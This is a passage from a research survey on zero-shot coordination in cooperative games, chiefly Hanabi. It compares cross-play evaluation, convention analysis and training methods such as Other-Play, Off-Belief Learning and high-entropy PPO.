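Testers should report the mean and standard deviation of the agent's scores, along with each partner's self-play score. Bard and colleagues also recommend a cross-play matrix for the pool itself. If its members already play well together, they probably have similar conventions, which makes the pool less varied than it seems. The five competent programs in the study by Canaan and colleagues averaged 14.8 points with one another, slightly more than in self-play. A pool of these five would mainly show whether an agent can play with programs of that type.

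### Finding out what the agents' signals mean

Cross-play scores can show that two agents misunderstand each other, but not which signals are responsible. To find out, researchers record many self-play games, tabulate how often an agent responds to each of its partner's actions with each of its own, and convert the counts to percentages. In two-player Hanabi, the full table has 20 rows and 20 columns because there are 20 possible actions (five plays, five discards, five colour hints and five rank hints).

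In Bard and colleagues' tables, the ACHA agent that used colour hints to suggest discarding the fourth card discarded that card after 37% to 45% of such hints, whichever colour its partner named. Two separately trained Rainbow agents had more natural habits, which were also similar to each other. After a hint about 1s, one played its newest card 50% of the time and the other 54%.

Hu and colleagues used the same kind of table to compare the SAD agent with the best cross-play score to its worst partner. One agent used a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but the other understood it as "play your second card". If the first agent gives this hint to get a useless card discarded, its partner instead plays a card that may not fit on any stack, which could lose the team a life. Misunderstandings like this help explain why the 12 basic SAD agents averaged 23.97 in self-play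 but only 2.52 in cross-play.

The tables can also reveal conflicting conventions that lower scores only a little. Hu and colleagues trained two separate groups of four agents, in which each agent played with every member of its group. The agents averaged about 23.5 points within their own group and about 20 with agents from the other group. The tables showed that the groups used colour hints very differently, but the agents gave so few of these hints that the scores stayed fairly high. A partner who relied on colour hints would probably have had more trouble.

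These tables describe a convention only roughly. They cover only one preceding action and average over every situation in which it occurred, so two agents with similar tables may still disagree about when a signal applies.

*The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) looks for hidden meaning differently. For each card a player plays, it calculates the probability of failure from only grounded information, meaning the literal hints and the cards the player can see.

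Suppose hints have told a player that a card is red or blue and is not a 1. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3. After counting the visible cards, the player finds that the card could be any of eight, three of which are playable (one red 2 and two blue 4s). If the player has no hints about the rest of their hand, playing the card has a 5/8 probability of failing.

The convention gap is the average probability that a play will fail, given grounded information, minus the share of plays that actually fail. In 425 online games between people, the average probability was 31.4%, but only 5.3% of plays failed, a gap of about 26 percentage points. When seven simple rule-based programs played in every combination, the gap was −0.6 points.

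If the shuffle is fair and players use only what happens in the game, a nonzero gap shows that their partners' choices carried information beyond the literal hints, but not that the information came from a private code. The people in these games played on a site whose community publishes its conventions, so many may have learned the same system. A partner who simply prefers to hint at playable cards also produces a positive gap. Fukushima and colleagues note that separating such explanations requires an intervention, such as changing the partner.

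### How to score a lost game

A comparison of cross-play results can depend on how researchers score a bomb-out, as with SmartBot and FireFlower in self-play. Canaan and colleagues call scoring "strict" if a bomb-out counts as zero and "lenient" if the team keeps its points.

Let b be the share of games that end in a bomb-out, c the average score in the other games, and f the average number of cards on the stacks when a team bombs out. The strict average is (1 − b) × c, and the lenient average adds b × f. Bard and colleagues found that the choice between the two averages matters more in ad hoc play than in self-play, where b is usually small.

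Fukushima and colleagues calculated both averages for three sets of two-player games. The first consists of the 425 online games between people. The second contains 2,040 games from an earlier experiment, in which people played with one of three hand-written programs. The third contains 4,900 simulated games among the seven rule-based programs.

| | Two people | Person and program | Two programs |
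|---|---|---|---|
| Share of bomb-outs | 20.5% | 57.4% | 26.0% |
| Average score in other games | 23.3 | 16.9 | 14.5 |
| Average points at a bomb-out | 8.9 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Strict average | 18.5 | 7.2 | 10.7 |
| Lenient average | 20.3 | 12.1 | 11.7 |

Under strict scoring, teams of a person and a program scored 3.5 points lower than teams of two programs. Under lenient scoring they scored 0.4 points higher, which is well within the margin of error. The mixed teams bombed out more than twice as often, but they scored higher when they survived and had more points when they failed. These advantages made up for the extra bomb-outs under lenient scoring but not under strict scoring.

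The choice of partners affects this comparison too. Every bomb-out between two programs involved the one designed to play recklessly. Without that program, the two scoring methods would have given the same average for teams of programs.

*The Hanabi Challenge* and the more recent *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) both use strict scoring, which penalises agents whose signals lead a partner into fatal mistakes. But a team that fails gets zero whether it fails after two cards or 20. Strict scoring can also slow learning because, as Canaan and colleagues point out, an agent that scores zero in nearly all its early games gets little indication of which moves were good.

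Lenient scoring is common in experiments with people. Hu and colleagues used it when they tested their agents with human partners, and consider it more suitable for first meetings. They also reported how often teams bombed out, which shows how much of a lenient average may come from games that score zero under the published rules.

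## Which training methods produce agents that can play with strangers, and why?

Methods for zero-shot coordination change how the training partner behaves, or what the agent assumes about that partner, so that private codes no longer help. The methods remove different kinds of convention, and none removes them all.

### Other-Play

Other-Play, which Hu and colleagues proposed in 2020, targets conventions that treat symmetric things differently, such as colour codes in Hanabi. Let J(π₁, π₂) be the average score when the first player follows policy π₁ and the second follows π₂. The two training objectives are:

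- Self-play: maximise J(π₁, π₂)
- Other-Play: maximise the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all symmetries φ

Here φ(π₂) is the second player's policy after the relabelling φ. For example, if π₂ plays the newest card after a green hint, and φ swaps green and yellow, then φ(π₂) plays the newest card after a yellow hint.

In Hanabi, the symmetries are the 120 ways of rearranging the five colours. Before each training game, the program gives each player a separate random rearrangement, so a card that looks green to one player may look yellow to the other. Suppose an agent uses green hints to mean "play your newest card". The partner sees the hint as green in only one game in five, so the code usually fails and the agent gains little from learning it. A hint about rank looks the same to both players, so agents can still learn codes based on rank.

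Hu and colleagues prove that a policy's Other-Play score equals the score two players would get if each independently picked a random relabelling of that policy. The proof uses the fact that relabelling both players in the same way does not change their score. Developers who cannot agree on labels are in the same position as those two players, so they should aim for the policy with the best Other-Play score. If one developer uses Other-Play, the other cannot do better with a different method. This argument does not cover cases where several different policies tie for the best score.

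To test the method, the researchers added it to SAD. They trained 12 agents in each of four ways, using four network designs with three seeds each. Some agents also learned to predict whether their cards were playable, as an auxiliary task.

| Training | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD + Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
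| SAD + auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD + both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

Other-Play barely lowered self-play scores and raised cross-play scores by nearly 13 points. The auxiliary task raised cross-play scores even more, although it has nothing to do with symmetry. Hu and colleagues think it encourages agents to act on grounded information and confident predictions. Network size mattered too. Among agents trained with Other-Play, those with the simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly, but those with more complex networks learned more varied strategies and scored lower in cross-play.

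One of the less compatible SAD + Other-Play agents used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". Rearranging the colours does not affect this convention, because hints of every colour mean the same thing. Other-Play therefore does not prevent it, even though a different agent could just as well use colour hints to mean "play your fourth card".

Other-Play also requires researchers to supply the symmetries. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) presents a way to learn them from play instead. The method looks for relabellings that leave the average scores of policies unchanged, a wider class than those that leave the rules unchanged. Using this class improved zero-shot coordination, but the result depends heavily on which policies the method learns from.

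Muglich and colleagues trained agents to read conventions rather than avoid them. They started with 13 SAD agents that averaged only 6.26 in cross-play, and trained a new agent to play well with six of them. It averaged 10.29 with the other seven. A second version, which also used a network trained to infer hidden cards from the play of the same six agents, averaged 12.36. Training with several sets of conventions therefore helped with new ones, but the scores stayed far below those of agents that had avoided such conventions.

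### Off-Belief Learning

Another way to avoid private codes is to start from a partner whose moves have no hidden meaning. In k-level reasoning, which comes from behavioural game theory, a level-0 player moves at random, a level-1 player learns the best response to level 0, a level-2 player learns the best response to level 1, and so on. A random player chooses hints without regard to the cards, so a level-1 player can learn only grounded information from them. But the level-1 player also has little reason to give hints, because it expects its partner to move at random and not act on them.

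*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) separates what an agent assumes about past play from what it assumes about future play. A level-1 agent interprets all past moves as if a random player had made them, but expects everyone to play the level-1 policy from now on. It gives useful hints because it expects its partner to act on the facts they reveal. A level-2 agent interprets past moves as if level-1 players had made them and expects level-2 play in future, and higher levels follow the same pattern.

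Let π₀ be the policy at the level below, π₁ the policy the agent is learning, and h everything a player has seen so far. The value of the player's position is

V(h) = the sum, over every possible full state x of the game, of P(x | h, π₀) × V₁(x)

P(x | h, π₀) is the probability of x if π₀ made all the moves so far, and V₁(x) is the expected future score if everyone plays π₁ from x onwards.

Suppose a partner points out a green card, and the receiver works out from the visible cards that it is equally likely to be any of four, one of which is playable. A level-1 agent assumes the hint came from a random player, who would be just as likely to give it about any of the four, so it puts the chance that the card is playable at 25%. A level-2 agent assumes the hint came from a level-1 player, and has learned to expect helpful hints without agreeing on a code with anyone. If a level-1 player gives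 this hint in 60% of the situations where the card is playable and in 10% of those where it isn't, the level-2 agent puts the chance at (0.25 × 0.6) / (0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.1), or 67%.

The partner can see the agent's hand when choosing a hint, so an agent trained on real outcomes would learn what such hints tend to mean. Hu and colleagues prevent this with a separate network, which learns from games between level-0 players to guess a player's hidden hand. On each turn, the program replaces the agent's real hand with a guess from this network, simulates the agent's move and the partner's reply, and trains the agent on the simulated result.

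"Off-Belief Learning" first compares the methods in a small game. Alice sees whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob earns the team 10 points for a correct guess or loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal with a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet. She can also end the game, which earns 1 point, and Bob can decline to guess, which earns 0.5. Self-play agents used the light and scored 10 with their own partners, but with strangers they scored 10 about half the time and −10 the rest, because "on" meant "cat" in some runs and "dog" in others. Level-1 Off-Belief agents removed the barrier and scored 5 with everyone. Agents that learned the best response to a random player ended the game for 1 point.

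Hu and colleagues prove that, for a given π₀, the method has exactly one solution. The policy sets each move's probability according to its value, so moves of equal value are equally likely. Beliefs depend only on π₀, which stays fixed during training, so the value of every possible last move is also fixed. Those values determine how the agent makes its last move, which fixes the value of the move before it, and so on back to the start. This argument does not apply to self-play, where the meaning of a hint depends on the policy the agents are still learning.

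In two-player Hanabi, the average scores over five runs were as follows. The Other-Play agents used the same network design.

| Training | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 |

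The level-1 result estimates how well a team can do without conventions. Level-1 agents knew both the colour and the rank of more than 60% of the cards they played. In about 28% of plays, they knew only the rank, but the card was safe to play whatever its colour. Agents at higher levels played fewer fully identified cards and relied more on inference from their partner's choices.

The proof covers only games in which players take turns. Players who move at the same time can be put in an artificial order, with each choice kept secret until both have moved, but this does not always help. In the lever game, the second player would assume that the first had pulled one of the ten levers at random. Each of the nine levers that pay 1 would then be worth 0.1 on average and the odd lever only 0.09, so the agent would pick one of the nine and rarely match a stranger. *Expected Return Symmetries* also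 lists the lever game, which Other-Play solves, as one where Off-Belief Learning fails.

### K-level reasoning with changing partners

K-level reasoning did badly in Hanabi at first. In 2020, Hu and colleagues trained ten levels one after another, and no level averaged more than 7 points in cross-play. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) reported much better results with a different implementation. The fifth level scored 17.17 when they trained the levels in sequence and 22.14 with all the levels trained at once.

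An agent trained with a fixed partner can learn that partner's quirks. When Cui and colleagues trained the levels in sequence, their level-5 agents averaged 22.77 with the level-4 agents they had trained with, but 17.04 with level-4 agents from other runs. The share of games that ended in a bomb-out was 0.4% with the familiar partners and about 20% with the unfamiliar ones. When the levels trained simultaneously, the agents averaged 23.47 with familiar partners and 23.16 with unfamiliar ones, and bomb-outs stayed below 1%.

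In simultaneous training, each level moves almost at random at first and becomes more predictable as it learns. The level above therefore meets many versions of its partner, most of them noisier than the final one. Noisy moves reveal less about the hidden cards, so the agent has to rely more on grounded information. To test this, the researchers trained networks to guess hidden cards from level-1 agents' moves. The guesses were less accurate when the moves came from many stages of training than when they came from the final agent alone.

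Cui and colleagues also trained an agent to play with all the levels, mostly the highest two. It scored 23.29 in cross-play, close to Off-Belief Learning's score, without using known symmetries or simulated hands.

### Adding randomness directly

Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, show that a common training setting, the entropy coefficient, can do much to help agents play with strangers. Entropy measures how random a choice is. If an agent takes its possible actions with probabilities p, its entropy is −Σ p ln p, which is zero when one action is certain and highest when all are equally likely. Many learning programs reward entropy during training so that agents keep exploring, and the entropy coefficient sets the size of this bonus relative to the game's score.

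The researchers illustrate the effect with a game in which two players choose A, B or C at the same time and receive the same payoff.

| | Partner chooses A | Partner chooses B | Partner chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses A** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Player chooses B** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Player chooses C** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A and B are symmetric, so self-play leads a pair to settle on either one and earn 2. But in a large population, about half the agents will have learned A and half B, so strangers earn 2 half the time and −2 half the time, for an average of 0. Agents that choose C earn 1 with anyone.

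Suppose both players choose A and B equally often. The expected gains and losses from playing A then cancel out except when the partner chooses C, so the value of A equals the probability of C. The same is true of B, while C is always worth 1. With an entropy bonus, training settles where each action's probability is proportional to e^(value / bonus coefficient). At a coefficient of 1.2, C has a probability of 0.44, and A and B have 0.28 each.

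Suppose one player starts to choose A one percentage point more often than B. A becomes worth 0.04 more than B to the partner, who then also favours A. At a coefficient of 1.0, the partner favours A by about 1.08 points, so the preference grows with each response until it becomes a convention. At 1.2, the partner favours A by only about 0.93 points, and the preference dies out. In experiments by Forkel and colleagues, agents likewise stopped favouring A or B somewhere between 1.0 and 1.2.

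Their theorem extends this to every Dec-POMDP. Each has a finite threshold for the entropy coefficient, above which training leads to the same joint policy from any starting point. This policy respects every symmetry of the game, so agents from different runs score as well with each other as with copies of themselves.

The theorem assumes that the agent has a separate adjustable number for each action after every possible history, and that training follows the exact direction of improvement in infinitely small steps. An earlier version of the paper also covered ordinary training, which uses larger steps and noisy estimates, but Forkel and colleagues found a mistake in that part of the proof. They still conjecture that the result holds. Neither version covers the neural networks that Hanabi requires.

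The theorem also does not guarantee a good policy. With a very large bonus, agents move almost at random. Even with a bonus of 1.2 in the three-action game, two agents that follow their learned probabilities average only 0.69. Forkel and colleagues therefore make agents take their most probable action after training, which does not break any symmetry. Since higher-valued actions have higher probabilities, both agents in this game choose C, the action that training rated best, and the pair earns 1.

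### High entropy in Hanabi

Forkel and colleagues trained their Hanabi agents with independent proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method in which each agent learns from its own observations and limits how much its policy changes at each update. They compared an entropy coefficient of 0.01 with one of 0.05, or 0.08 with five players. They also tried a split network, in which one part stores only public information and the other processes the partners' current hands. Each cell of the table gives the self-play score followed by the cross-play score.

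| Training | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, low entropy | 24.51 / 15.45 | 24.76 / 3.57 | 24.59 / 0.31 | 24.09 / 0.32 |
| PPO, high entropy | 24.48 / 24.45 | 24.48 / 24.28 | 24.34 / 24.10 | 23.32 / 21.27 |
| PPO, high entropy, split network | 24.49 / 24.46 | 24.66 / 24.55 | 24.55 / 24.30 | 23.73 / 23.59 |
| Off-Belief Learning, new version | 24.35 / 24.30 | 24.48 / 24.47 | – | – |

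With two players, high entropy nearly closed the gap between self-play and cross-play. The resulting cross-play score beat the previous record of 24.30, set by an extension of Off-Belief Learning, and was only about 0.2 below Ataraxos's self-play score. With three players, the ordinary network scored slightly less than the new version of Off-Belief Learning, and the split network slightly more. A two-player PPO run took more than 40 hours on one graphics processor, compared with more than 240 hours for six levels of Off-Belief Learning.

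The researchers chose the coefficient of 0.05 in one set of runs, then trained new agents to measure the score, to avoid reporting a lucky result. But each entry is based on only four or five runs, and low-entropy results can vary widely between sets of runs. In the paper's appendix, another set of two-player agents with a coefficient of 0.01 averaged 22.78 in cross-play rather than 15.45.

Agents also played well with partners trained at different coefficients, as long as both coefficients were high and close together. Networks that remember only their latest observation needed much higher coefficients. Forkel and colleagues suggest that these agents struggle to understand what their partners intend and so depend on very specialised signals. By contrast, Bard and colleagues had suggested that Rainbow's short memory ruled out most complicated codes. The learning methods differ, so both explanations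 could be right.

### Where high entropy fails

The result depends on other training settings. PPO estimates how good a move is partly from what happens later in the game and partly from the predictions of a second network, the critic. Lowering a setting called λ gives the critic more weight. At an entropy coefficient of 0.05, lowering λ from 0.9 to 0.8 left the two-player self-play score almost unchanged, at 24.51, but cut cross-play from 24.48 to 16.18. If the critic happens to overrate one colour, it can push agents towards a colour code despite the entropy bonus. Raising the entropy coefficient to 0.10 brought cross-play back to 24.32.

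The form of the bonus also matters. In the theorem, as in PPO, the bonus makes each choice more random but, unlike maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, does not reward agents for reaching situations where they can be random later. Forkel and colleagues modify the three-action game so that a payoff of 2 leads to an extra round with ten meaningless actions. Maximum-entropy learning then gives agents a reason to agree on A or B, because matching lets them earn a larger entropy bonus in the extra round. A larger coefficient strengthens this incentive.

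In some games, an entropy coefficient high enough to remove conventions also prevents agents from learning the best policy that respects the symmetries. Forkel and colleagues show this with a version of the cat-and-dog game in which Bob gets 1 point for declining to guess. When Alice loses 3 points for showing Bob the pet, the best such policy is to show it and score 7, and agents learn this policy at coefficients of 8.1 and above. At 8.1, Bob names the pet he has seen only about 71% of the time during training. He declines to guess 23% of the time and guesses wrongly 6% of the time, so showing him the pet earns about 6.7 points before the penalty, enough to justify losing 3. If the penalty rises to 8, Alice scores more with this Bob by ending the game for 1 point, although showing the pet would earn 2 if Bob always named it correctly.

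A second example is a one-round game in which players earn 3 if both choose A or both choose B, 2 if both choose C, and nothing if their choices differ. Strangers do best by choosing C. But when everyone chooses almost at random, A and B are worth more than C, so high entropy makes agents more likely to choose them. If both players then choose equally between their two most probable actions, they earn 1.5 on average. High entropy likewise favours the nine identical levers in the lever game over the odd one. Removing agents' preference among symmetric options is not enough when they must also recognise that they should avoid those options.

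In some games, no option is better than the others. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, designed a game in which two players can point at cards for seven steps, then must privately pick the same one of five cards. Ordinary PPO agents matched perfectly with their own partners but only at chance level with strangers. Other-Play agents matched at chance level with both, and no entropy coefficient up to 100,000 raised matching with strangers above chance.

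The researchers' own method builds on Other-Play. It lets each agent see which parts of the scene its partner's network is focusing on, and trains the agents to focus on the same object. These agents matched 87% of the time in self-play and 82% in cross-play. When they couldn't see their partner's focus, they did no better than with Other-Play alone. The other agents never had this information, so the results are not a like-for-like comparison of training methods. They do show that when several choices remain symmetric, strangers need a cue during the game as well as training that discourages private codes.

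### What the result means for Hanabi as a benchmark

Two-player Hanabi agents trained with high entropy lose only 0.03 points when they play with agents from other training runs instead of their own partners. A new method therefore has little room to show an improvement in inter-seed cross-play in the two-player game. There is more room with five players, where the best cross-play score is 23.59, while the hat code averages 24.89 among players who all know it.

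The result also changes how to read earlier experiments. With two players, the low coefficient gave a slightly higher self-play score than the high one, 24.51 against 24.48, but a cross-play score 9 points lower. With three players, it scored 0.28 higher in self-play and more than 20 points lower in cross-play. A researcher who chose settings by their self-play scores would have picked agents that could not play with strangers, and might have blamed the learning method. Forkel and colleagues recommend measuring both scores and trying a much wider range of entropy coefficients. A specialised method now has to beat ordinary PPO tuned in this way before researchers can attribute its high cross-play score to its extra machinery.

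Agents with high cross-play scores may still use conventions. The level-1 Off-Belief agents, which rely only on grounded information, average about 21 points, and the high-entropy agents score about 3.5 points more. At least part of that difference probably comes from inferring why a partner chose a particular move. Separate runs can make the same inferences because the same training procedure leads them to the same policy. Wolski and colleagues found that Other-Play agents also remained compatible across 11 implementations in another game, Yōkai, but they did not test high entropy as a separate method, and all their agents used the same learning rule. A partner that learned to play another way may draw different inferences from the same hint.

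## Is it enough that copies of one method can play together?

Hu and colleagues described cross-play within one method as a "cheap proxy" for the harder test of whether the method could produce agents that coordinate with people. In *Entropy is all you need for Inter-Seed Cross-Play in Hanabi*, Forkel and Foerster (2025) first reported that agents trained with high entropy do almost as well on this proxy as in self-play in two-player Hanabi. As the title indicates, the result is limited to inter-seed cross-play. All the partners come from one program, so a high score may depend on something that the runs share and a stranger lacks.

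### Runs that end up alike

The Rainbow agents played well with one another but badly with rule-based programs. Canaan and colleagues did not determine whether the agents more often misled these partners or misread the partners' hints.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (Hui, Yu and colleagues, 2025) raises the same objection to cross-play within any one method, because agents that share a network design may already have implicit knowledge of their partners when they are tested.

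Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, measured how much the similarity between an agent's training partner and a new partner matters. They had the agent play with the new partner and checked, at each of the new partner's turns, whether the training partner would have made the same move. They defined similarity as the share of moves that matched. For an agent trained with copies of itself, this is how often the new partner makes the move the agent would have made in its place.

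The researchers trained ten Hanabi agents with each of three self-play methods and tested all 900 pairings for 10,000 games each. Scores rose almost linearly with the similarity of the paired agents' policies, with a correlation between 0.874 and 0.905 depending on the method (1 would be a perfect straight line). A high cross-play score may therefore show only that separate runs arrive at nearly the same policy.

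### When several policies are equally good

A method can also fail in the opposite way, when different runs produce different policies that are equally good by the method's own standard. In arguing for Other-Play, Hu and colleagues assumed that only one policy has the best Other-Play score. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) shows that this is not always true.

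In the label-free coordination problem, each developer receives a copy of the same game with random new names for the players, actions and observations. The developer trains a whole team on that copy and keeps one player. The players from different developers then play together in the original game. The goal is to find the learning algorithm that gives the highest average score when every developer uses it.

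One example is a game with two levers and two rounds. In each round, the two players score 1 if they pull the same lever and −1 if they don't. After the first round, each player sees which lever the other pulled.

Nothing distinguishes the levers at first, so both players choose at random and match half the time. If they miss, they choose at random again. If they match, they can guarantee another match by either both repeating the lever they just pulled or both switching to the other one. Relabelling the levers does not rule out either plan, because "the lever we matched on" refers to the same lever under any labels.

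The first round is worth 0 on average. If both players have the same plan, the second is worth 1 after a match and 0 after a miss, so the average total is 0.5. If one player repeats after a match and the other switches, they always miss, and the average total is −0.5.

| | Partner repeats | Partner switches |
|---|---|---|
| **Player repeats** | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| **Player switches** | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Both plans have the best possible Other-Play score. In Treutlein and colleagues' experiments, Other-Play learned each about equally often, so two separately trained agents would average about 0 together. They suggest that ties like this, rather than imperfect training, may explain why SAD agents with Other-Play scored more than 8 points lower in cross-play than in self-play.

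Treutlein and colleagues propose a rule for breaking ties. Each developer trains several policies with Other-Play, scores each one with a tie-breaking function that all developers share, and keeps the policy with the highest score. The function must give a policy the same score however the game is labeled. To build one, they replace the labels in the record of each game with numbers based on order of appearance. A neural network with random weights then turns each record into a number, and the policy's score is the average of these numbers over many games.

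The remedy works only if a developer's set includes a policy of the preferred kind. If training produces repeaters and switchers equally often, a set of four will lack the preferred kind one time in 16, and a set of 32 almost never will. The researchers prove that an ideal version of the method solves the label-free problem, and in their experiments the method scored close to the best possible.

Treutlein and colleagues still find this solution unsatisfying because everyone has to use the same random network, which is the kind of arbitrary agreement that zero-shot coordination should do without. A natural preference, such as one for simpler plans, might justify repeating over switching, but some games offer no such preference.

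In another of their examples, one player has an extra task in a third round, so the two players are no longer interchangeable. After a miss, the pair can be sure of matching next time if one player switches levers and the other stays put, but the extra task gives no good reason to pick either player as the one who switches. Treutlein and colleagues think sensible strangers would choose at random again. No optimal solution to the label-free problem does this, because choosing at random scores lower than following an agreed tie-break.

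They therefore propose a stricter definition of zero-shot coordination, in which developers can agree on the main ideas of a learning algorithm but cannot share random seeds, settings or code. The definition is informal, since there is no sharp line between an idea and an implementation detail, but it suggests a test that varies more than the seed.

### One method in many implementations

Wolski and colleagues ran such a test in August 2026 using Yōkai, a cooperative card game that other researchers had proposed as an alternative to Hanabi. They imitated the differences that independent teams would introduce when programming the same method, rather than hiring such teams.

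The researchers made 22 implementations of Other-Play, all trained with PPO. These varied in network type, entropy coefficient, number of layers, starting weights, learning-rate schedule and other details. They trained each implementation eight times, producing 176 policies. They then discarded the 11 implementations whose average self-play score was below 5, since testing incompetent agents would show little about compatibility.

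In the other 11 implementations, agents averaged 4.89 (95% confidence interval 4.61 to 5.17) with partners from the same implementation and 4.85 (4.75 to 4.94) with partners from different ones. These intervals are consistent with a gap of a few tenths of a point, but not with a collapse like that of self-play agents in Hanabi.

This is a good answer to the worry that inter-seed scores depend on one program's quirks, at least for Other-Play in Yōkai. Discarding weak implementations does not undermine it much, because developers can also check self-play scores before releasing an agent. But one team wrote all the programs, and the remaining ones were more alike than the original 22 because the filter removed every network without memory.

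The study covers one game, one base algorithm and one method for zero-shot coordination. Other combinations may be more fragile. In Hanabi, for example, high-entropy training was more fragile when PPO's λ setting changed. Wolski and colleagues leave open whether their finding extends to Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, or to Off-Belief Learning.

A method's inter-seed score, and even the apparent benefit of Other-Play, can also depend heavily on who trains the agents and how. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, adding Other-Play to SAD greatly raised cross-play scores. When Yu and colleagues trained their own versions for Hanabi, adding Other-Play lowered the average cross-play score from 14.12 to 11.35. The two groups' agents never played each other, so these results don't measure how well separate implementations play together.

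### Why more pairings are not always more evidence

Researchers can easily underestimate the margin of error of the scores in a cross-play matrix because each agent contributes to several of them. For example, eight runs form 28 pairs, and one weak run lowers seven of the 28 scores.

Suppose a pair's score is the average of two numbers, one for the quality of each run. If researchers apply the usual standard error formula to all 28 scores, they will get only about a third of the true standard error. They could mistake a chance difference between two methods for a real one.

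Wolski and colleagues avoid this error with the one-pairing rule, which Forkel and colleagues proposed. With runs A to H, the pairs could be A–B, C–D, E–F and G–H. These four scores share no runs, so the usual formula for the margin of error works. In this simple case, they also estimate the average as precisely as all 28 scores do, because both calculations weight every run equally. When scores depend more on how well two particular runs work together, the full matrix gives a more precise average, but researchers need another way to calculate its margin of error.

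In the Yōkai study, three of one implementation's eight runs were clearly weaker than the other five, and 18 of the 28 possible pairs include at least one of them. Wolski and colleagues warn that these runs could distort the average if every run plays every other. But if researchers choose four separate pairs at random, the same share of pairs will, on average, include a weak run. Using each run in only one pair therefore corrects the margin of error more than the average. Researchers can only learn how often an implementation produces weak agents by training more runs.

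### Partners trained by other methods

Pairing agents from many implementations of Other-Play still tests only one method. In *Any-Play*, Lucas and Allen (2022) paired agents trained by different methods. They collected 128 two-player Hanabi agents trained in nine ways and had every pair play 2,500 games, about 41 million in total.

Lucas and Allen call the usual test intra-algorithm cross-play. Their broader test, inter-algorithm cross-play, averages an agent's scores with agents from all the other methods in the pool. That average depends on the pool, so agents designed to play with strangers may have an advantage if most of the pool was designed the same way. They therefore added a one-sided test, which pairs agents designed for strangers only with agents that were not. The second group came from SAD and two standard methods, independent Q-learning and value decomposition networks.

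| Training | Self-play | Same method | Other methods | Partners not built for strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.9 | 4.5 | 7.3 | – |
| SAD + Other-Play | 23.9 | 15.3 | 12.2 | 5.8 |
| SAD + auxiliary task | 24.1 | 17.7 | 13.1 | 5.9 |
| SAD + auxiliary task + Other-Play | 24.1 | 22.1 | 13.1 | 5.6 |
| Off-Belief Learning | 24.2 | 24.2 | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| SAD + auxiliary task + Any-Play | 22.5 | 20.4 | 14.2 | 7.4 |

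Off-Belief Learning scores highest of the methods when its agents are paired with each other, but lowest when they are paired with agents trained by other methods. Its training runs reliably converge on the same policy, but nothing leads other methods to converge on that policy.

Any-Play, Lucas and Allen's method, trains an agent to cooperate with a partner that plays in many styles. At the start of each game, the partner receives a random number, and the pair earns a bonus if the agent works out the number from the way the partner plays. This pushes the partner to develop distinct styles. Only the agent takes part in the tests. Its average of 7.4 with partners not designed to play with strangers was the highest of any method, though less than a third of the maximum.

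In eight of the nine methods, agents that scored higher with the same method also tended to score higher with other methods, with a correlation of about 0.95. Including the ninth, Off-Belief Learning, lowers the correlation to only 0.24. This exception matters because a researcher choosing a method by its inter-seed cross-play scores would have picked Off-Belief Learning.

The choice of agents limits how far that pattern generalizes. All 104 agents that Lucas and Allen took from earlier work used Q-learning, and 74 of them also used SAD, so many of the "other methods" were closely related. The reported standard errors, mostly about 0.01, reflect the large number of games, not the number of training runs. Only five of the agents came from Off-Belief Learning, and running more games with those five would not show how a sixth would have played.

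A low score in the one-sided test is also hard to interpret, because an agent can fail when its partner chose arbitrarily. In the lever game, an agent that pulls the odd lever scores nothing with a self-play partner. As Treutlein and colleagues point out, an agent trained to suit a population of self-play partners would choose at random among the other nine levers and so never match an agent designed for strangers.

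Lucas and Allen did not test Any-Play with people, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where Allen worked, acknowledged this. They left open whether inter-algorithm scores predict which agents people prefer.

### Choosing partners that demand different skills

If the result depends so much on the pool of test partners, researchers need a principled way to choose them. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* treats this choice as a central issue. In *ZSC-Eval*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) propose a procedure for it and apply the procedure mainly to Overcooked, a game in which players prepare and serve meals in a shared kitchen.

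The first step is to train partners with different preferences. A partner earns the game's normal reward plus a bonus or penalty for certain events, such as picking up a particular ingredient. Keeping the normal reward discourages sabotage. A second agent, which earns only the normal reward, trains alongside each partner and learns a policy that is approximately the best response to it.

Next, Wang and colleagues choose a varied set of partners. Two partners can behave differently and still require the same best response, so the researchers compare the best responses. They count how often each best response causes various events, measure the similarity of these counts for each pair, and use the determinant of the resulting table as the measure of diversity. If the counts are scaled to length 1, two best responses with similarity s have a diversity of 1 − s², which is 0 if they are identical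 and 1 if they have nothing in common. The final pool also includes earlier, less skilled versions of the chosen partners.

The researchers then divide the tested agent's score with each partner by the score of that partner's best response. If an agent scores 60 with each of two partners, and their best responses score 80 and 120, it achieves 75% of what is possible with the first partner and 50% with the second. Averaging raw scores would hide this difference. Wang and colleagues average only the middle half of these ratios to limit the effect of extreme results.

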